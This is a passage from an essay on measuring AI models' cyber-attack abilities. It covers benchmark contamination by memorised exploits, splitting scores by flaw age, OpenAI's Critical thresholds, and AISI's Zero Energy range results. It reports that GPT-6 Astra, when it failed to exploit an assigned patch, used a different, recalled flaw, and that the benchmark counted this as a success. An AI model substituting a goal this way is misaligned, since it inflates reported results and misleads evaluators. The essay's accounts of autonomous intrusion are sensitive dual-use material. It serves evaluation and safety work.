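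They also say that relying on old material is a problem because whenever someone publishes a list of the ten most important kinds of vulnerability, defenders fix those and attackers move on to others. A model may therefore have learned many attacks that are no longer common. Test designers can address this by choosing old techniques that still work on today's networks, instead of reusing whatever old challenges are available.

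Counting every success equally, which gives the 58%, is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the model gets in. But very different models can have the same total:

| | Old flaws solved | Fresh flaws solved | Overall score | Expected success if 90% of targets have old flaws | Expected success if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 58% | 74.5% | 30.5% |
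| Model B | 30 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 58% | 52% | 68% |

Model A is more dangerous than Model B to neglected networks but less dangerous to well-maintained ones. The overall score can also hide progress. If the next version of Model A solved 20 fresh tasks instead of 10, its success rate on fresh flaws would double, but the overall score would rise only from 58% to 68%.

Reporting scores for old and fresh items separately is usually best. A reader who sees 80% and 25% can calculate the expected success rate for any mix of targets, and the evaluator already has the results. But Angulo and colleagues found that only 39% of the 38 documents they reviewed fully reported scores by group, counting groups of any kind, not just old and fresh items. Developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety, disclosed less than benchmark papers or outside evaluators' reports. Angulo and colleagues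 attribute this to system cards covering dozens of tests in limited space.

They propose attaching a short form to each score, where the evaluator reports how they divided the items, whether they chose the division before seeing the results, how many items each group has and how uncertain each group's score is. Choosing the division in advance matters because someone who tries several cutoff dates can pick the one that makes the gap look large or small. Each group has fewer items than the whole test, so its score is less certain. For 10 successes in 40 tasks, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%.

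Separate scores can mislead too. The fresh flaws may be harder, so the 55-point gap doesn't necessarily measure the contribution of memory. The date is also only a rough guide to what the model remembers, and evaluators often can't tell from the logs. The form lets them answer "unknown" to questions about contamination, as outsiders will often have to when a model's training data is secret.

### OpenAI's perfect score on ExploitBench

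In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the result and adds that it may be "artificially inflated" because the model could have learned about these flaws in training.

In one task reported in the card, Astra received the description and patch for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to write a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, which the old version of V8 evidently also contained, and used that to run its own code. OpenAI doesn't say in how many of the other 40 tasks Astra also used a different flaw it recalled.

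The benchmark scored this as a success, but it was a failure at the task of turning a given patch into an exploit. ExploitGym's judges, who check that an exploit uses the assigned flaw, would have rejected it. The exploit would still be useful to an attacker whose target contains that old version of V8, because the attacker doesn't need a particular flaw. Probably few ordinary browsers are such targets, since Chrome normally updates itself. It is therefore fair to call the score "inflated" if it is supposed to predict attacks on Chrome, but less fair if it is supposed to predict attacks on software that bundles an outdated copy of V8.

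OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company then built a second test from more recent flaws because of concerns about contamination. The test contains 20 high-severity V8 flaws, all of which became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, gives Astra's score on this test as 39.0% and treats the gap between that score and 100% as the measure of how much the recent flaws matter.

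The two percentages probably measure different things. On the original benchmark, a model got full credit for a flaw if it managed to run its own code in any of five attempts. But 39.0% of 20 flaws is not a whole number, so the newer figure is more likely a share of attempts. If each flaw again got five attempts, 39 out of 100 succeeded. Those successes could have come from as few as eight flaws or from all 20, so under the original scoring, Astra's result on the recent flaws would be between 40% and 100%.

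Recent versions of V8 may also have better defences. So the published figures don't show whether memory contributed a great deal to the 100% or almost nothing. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing both results under the same scoring rule.

Factors other than a flaw's age also lower scores. noze gives Astra's result on ExploitGym as 42.4%, close to its result on the recent V8 flaws, although ExploitGym's flaws are mostly older. A near-perfect score isn't always a sign of contamination, either. On SRE-Bench, where models take apart 262 compiled programs made from 19 privately developed ones, Astra fully solved 99.2% within four tries, with no published solutions to remember.

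During the test on recent flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. An evaluator who threw out every run that used a flaw other than the assigned one would discard these discoveries along with the recalled exploit for CVE-2024-0517. Evaluators should label each unassigned flaw as either already public or discovered by the model.

### What OpenAI's thresholds require

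OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. It has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High but not Critical. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that threshold.

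A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Recall alone cannot satisfy the zero-day condition. A model could meet the condition about new strategies by combining old exploits in an original way. But the owner of a hardened system should already have patched the flaws those exploits need, so a model would usually need more than memory.

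Recalled exploits could count for more at the High level. OpenAI assessed that level with two tests, an internal set of CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, which consists of published vulnerabilities. A model could do well on CVE-Bench by remembering exploits. OpenAI has since retired both tests because its models had come too close to the maximum score.

It makes sense to count known flaws at a lower level and require new research at a higher one, because a model that only exploits known flaws cannot get into a fully patched system. But a model could do enormous damage without meeting either condition for Critical. The PaperCut attacker compromised 395 organizations within about two days, after PaperCut had disclosed the flaws. If a cheap model let thousands of people run similar campaigns against known flaws, the total harm might exceed that from a few zero-days.

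A company could avoid this gap by setting its threshold at a certain amount of expected extra damage. Known exploits would then count as much as new ones if they gave attackers something that existing tools did not. But expected damage is very hard to estimate, whereas experts can check whether a model has produced a working zero-day exploit.

OpenAI's decision about Astra barely depends on whether the ExploitBench score is inflated, because the Critical threshold concerns new flaws and new strategies. Better evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and had a working exploit chain after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also used a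 flaw it had found itself to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

On another internal test, Astra exploited 10 of 22 software targets and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited one. OpenAI based the targets on kinds of software in its internal systems, and 14 of them were programs that read file formats. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days.

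Outside testers were less sure about hardened targets. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also let Astra use the web and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. The disagreement is about how well protected the targets were, and neither company thinks that Astra got these results by remembering exploits.

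### The UK's test with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route into such a network when nobody has planted one.

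The models started with a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no further guidance. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

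This is strong evidence that the two models can do new research. Even AISI had not set out a solution, so the models had no walkthrough to remember. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

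The network may have had known flaws even without a planted route. Its software had only the patches available before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so any relevant flaws patched in between were open n-days. GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have memorized exploits for those flaws, because its knowledge cutoff came before the June flaws in OpenAI's newer V8 test. Both models must have relied heavily on remembered knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, as human researchers do.

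AISI lists several reasons for caution. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines exposed to the outside. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' defences for technical reasons. It had turned off the models' safeguards too, so the results don't describe what an ordinary user could do with them. These conditions made the attack easier, but they didn't give the models a solution to recall.

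AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both models are at the Critical level. The test resembles the second Critical condition, since the models received only a goal and had to work out how to reach it. But the test used a single small network without cloud services, real users or old equipment. Most real organizations have all three, which could make them harder to attack in some ways and easier in others.

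### Does recall still matter for the strongest models?

Models from companies other than OpenAI also find new flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, that its researchers found with an internal model. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found the same flaw independently, and that an attacker could use it to bypass Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop unapproved software from loading at startup.

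It matters little whether models like these succeeded on an old flaw "only" from memory, since they could probably have exploited many of the old flaws without it. Evaluators also learn little about such models from a test of old flaws once the scores reach 100%. Zero Energy now has the same problem. Its success rate clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, but can't show whether a future model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

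Memory can still save a strong model time and money. A remembered exploit may work in seconds, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent 15 hours on Zero Energy. An attacker with many targets would have good reason to try old exploits first and research new ones only for the targets that remained. Astra worked in the opposite order on CVE-2023-6702, trying new research first and then falling back on memory, but the case still shows that remembered flaws are useful even to a very capable model.

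Newly discovered flaws can also lead to exploits that later models memorize. Anthropic expects the fix for the EDK II flaw could take months to reach machines in use. If somebody publishes an exploit in the meantime, later models may learn it while many servers are still vulnerable.

The distinction between old and fresh flaws matters more for cheaper models and for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A weaker model is more likely to resemble Model A, scoring high on old flaws and low on fresh ones. A single total could then make it look close to the frontier when it isn't, and a test of fresh flaws alone could make it look harmless.

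Many attackers may also have to use open-weight models for now. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, while the PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or enforce safeguards on other people's computers.

Attackers without the strongest models may not be limited to old flaws. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes AI agents that exploited a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in. Cairn, the program directing the agents, is free, but the model behind them may not have been cheap or open-weight. An obscure medical application is also probably a much easier target than a browser. A cheaper model could therefore score zero on a test of new flaws that includes only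 browsers and operating systems, even if it could find new flaws in less carefully written software.

The gap between strong and cheap models on fresh flaws may not last long. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network. By November two models could reliably break into a much better protected network. If cheaper models improve at a similar rate, a low score on fresh flaws will be a poor guide to what cheap models can do a year later. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to test on old and fresh flaws separately before each release, because they can't take a model back if its score on fresh flaws turns out higher than they expected.
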